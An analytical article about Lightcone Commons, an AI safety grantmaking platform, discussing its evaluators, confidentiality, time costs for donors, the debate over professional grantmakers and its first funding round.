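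The evaluators share information too. Before evaluators see an application, Lightcone's staff rate it from one to five stars and add a score from Pangram, a tool that detects text written by AI. One reader asked whether the staff's criteria would end up determining where the money goes. They easily could, because evaluators don't have to read everything and may skip an application with one star. Relying on the same ratings removes much of the benefit of having several evaluators.

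Donors can correct for this by bringing in evaluators from elsewhere, who may use pseudonyms. But the donors who most need help are those who don't know anyone to bring in.

A shared pool of applications can save applicants time. Lightcone Commons has imported applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai. A separate Epistemics Fund, sponsored by the nonprofit Ought, also takes applications through the platform and enters them in the main round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. A group that would have spent 40 hours on each of five applications could save 160 hours by writing only one. But if an evaluator misjudges that application, all five funders may see the same mistaken comment.

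### No veto and many readers

Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to share the platform, so nobody can veto a grant. The lack of a veto protects unpopular groups from the kind of decision that delayed early grants to advocacy organisations at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It also exposes the platform to the unilateralist's curse, which will get worse as more donors join.

Evaluators can warn donors in their comments, but donors can ignore the warnings. Habryka may refuse to handle a payment through his own nonprofit or company, but the donor can still pay the applicant directly. Direct grants carry more risk because a donor can make them without any review. At the FTX Future Fund, by contrast, staff checked every regrant for possible harm.

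Confidentiality gets harder to protect as the platform grows. By default, all funders, evaluators and direct grantors can see an application, and Lightcone Commons' *Apply* page warns that they may choose to share it. If Anthropic employees join as donors, a researcher who wants to investigate Anthropic could be showing them the plan. Habryka's introductory call may keep out careless donors, but it can't remove that conflict of interest.

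Evaluators can limit who reads their notes, and Habryka expects more of them to do so as the number of donors grows. New donors would then see less of the reasoning they need to choose an evaluator. Applicants can't see the notes even under the most open standard setting, so they can't answer criticism the way ALLFED did after some recommenders doubted its honesty.

### Ten hours to choose an evaluator

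Habryka estimates that a donor who brings a trusted evaluator needs two or three hours for a round. A donor who trusts none of the evaluators yet should allow about 10 hours to read their notes and watch their debates, and one who wants to choose projects directly should allow about 50. With seven evaluators, 10 hours leaves less than an hour and a half for each.

That is enough to notice whether someone reasons clearly and takes objections seriously, but not to find out whether their earlier grants did any good, which the evaluators may not know either. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that he had worked far more than the required hours as a recommender and still could not seriously investigate every promising application. He advised anyone making a large donation to do their own research.

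Track records will help eventually, but they can mislead for years. Suppose seven evaluators are equally good, each recommends five different projects, and every project has a 30% chance of success. Evaluators will average 1.5 successes each. There is a 71% chance that at least one will have three or more by luck alone, and donors would send that person more money.

Donors can judge evaluators better by starting with a subject they know. An engineer who studies how AI models work internally could read what each evaluator wrote about proposals in that field and look for errors. An evaluator who is careful in that field may still judge a lobbying campaign poorly, but the engineer can easily rule out anyone who is confidently wrong. Donors who still trust nobody can reasonably protect themselves by giving less or leaving the platform, though this brings back the delay that the platform was supposed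 to fix.

### The dispute over professional grantmakers

Habryka doubts that grantmaking should be a full-time profession. He told Chen that full-time grantmakers don't get the experience of doing the work they fund, and that he prefers people who do such work and judge grants on the side. In his view, Coefficient Giving did well while many of its grantmakers were also part-time researchers who published their ideas. He thinks it has since abandoned that practice, rarely shows reasoning that outsiders can check, and makes some grants to protect its donors' reputations. Chen mostly agreed, and likes regranting because most regrantors have another job in the field.

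Coefficient's staff still publish some of their thinking, so the charge that it no longer does so is too sweeping. Jake Mendel and Luke Muehlhauser have written about how they make AI safety grants. According to the Balsa letter in Mowshowitz's post, Dylan Matthews of Coefficient recently published a calculation that a 1% chance of repealing the shipping law ten years early would be worth $1.7 million by the standard of its global health and wellbeing teams. A similar calculation for an AI safety grant would require the probability that the research prevents a disaster, which nobody knows.

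Full-time staff can also follow a group for years, or find founders for the projects that Muehlhauser thinks the field lacks. Part-time judges don't have enough hours for this. The writer Scott Alexander's grant programme received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that the programme passed over some great ideas because it could not evaluate them deeply enough, or because of complicated conflicts of interest. Such conflicts are a drawback of Habryka's approach, since people who work in a field have friends and rivals among the applicants.

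Habryka was harsher about Longview Philanthropy, which Chen believed would receive most of the money from Anthropic employees who could already give. Habryka thinks Longview relies on winning donors' personal trust, so it has to recommend grants that look respectable at a glance, which excludes most of the valuable ones. He also suspects that effective altruists overpraise its advisers because they fear the money would otherwise never reach charity. He called this "kind of a con". Chen warns that an AI edited the transcript and sometimes distorted what the speakers meant.

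Longview says it keeps some reports private so that it can take more risks. If so, its least respectable-looking grants may be the ones Habryka can't see, but outsiders can't check. Habryka also conceded that these advisers will probably give better advice than others in the same position, and he wanted donors to be suspicious of them rather than avoid them. An adviser who has known a donor for years can talk that donor out of a bad idea more easily than a stranger on a website can.

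The platform is also open to professional grantmakers. Parikh manages grant funds for a living, and any foundation can enter its own staff as evaluators. This could make it a good place to test Habryka's view, since full-time and part-time judges would be rating the same applications. Someone would have to record their ratings, including those for rejected projects, and check on the projects several years later.

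### The first round

Habryka planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round. His tentative list of donors at the launch was as follows:

| Donor | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
| ARM Fund | about $2 million |
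| Two named individuals | about $0.3 million |
| **Total** | **about $24.3 million** |

Tallinn and Moskovitz would have supplied about 62% of this, and the two funds that Parikh runs another 16%. Unless the anonymous donors were newcomers, nearly all the money came from people who had given to AI safety for years. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's investments are both heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could reduce their giving while also making Anthropic's staff poorer.

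Applications closed on 23 August, and recommendations were due around 23 October. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and posted a report on what it had funded. The round may have been larger than planned, since Manifund's table for 1 November put the platform's giving for 2026 at $45 million. A list of grants can show whether the money reached groups that Tallinn and Moskovitz had never supported, and how much went to the evaluators' own employers, but it will take much longer to learn whether the grants were good.

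The complaints at the launch were mostly practical. One reader calculated that applicants might wait two to five months, longer than at other major funders. Habryka replied that the average would be about two months once applications were always open, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions in two to three weeks. A researcher in India objected to a warning that grants there were nearly impossible, and suggested paying for research under a contract instead. Habryka agreed to look into it.

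The second round is due around 23 January 2027. Most of Anthropic's staff won't be able to sell their shares until the spring, so the busy new donors for whom Habryka built the platform probably won't arrive in large numbers before the third round.
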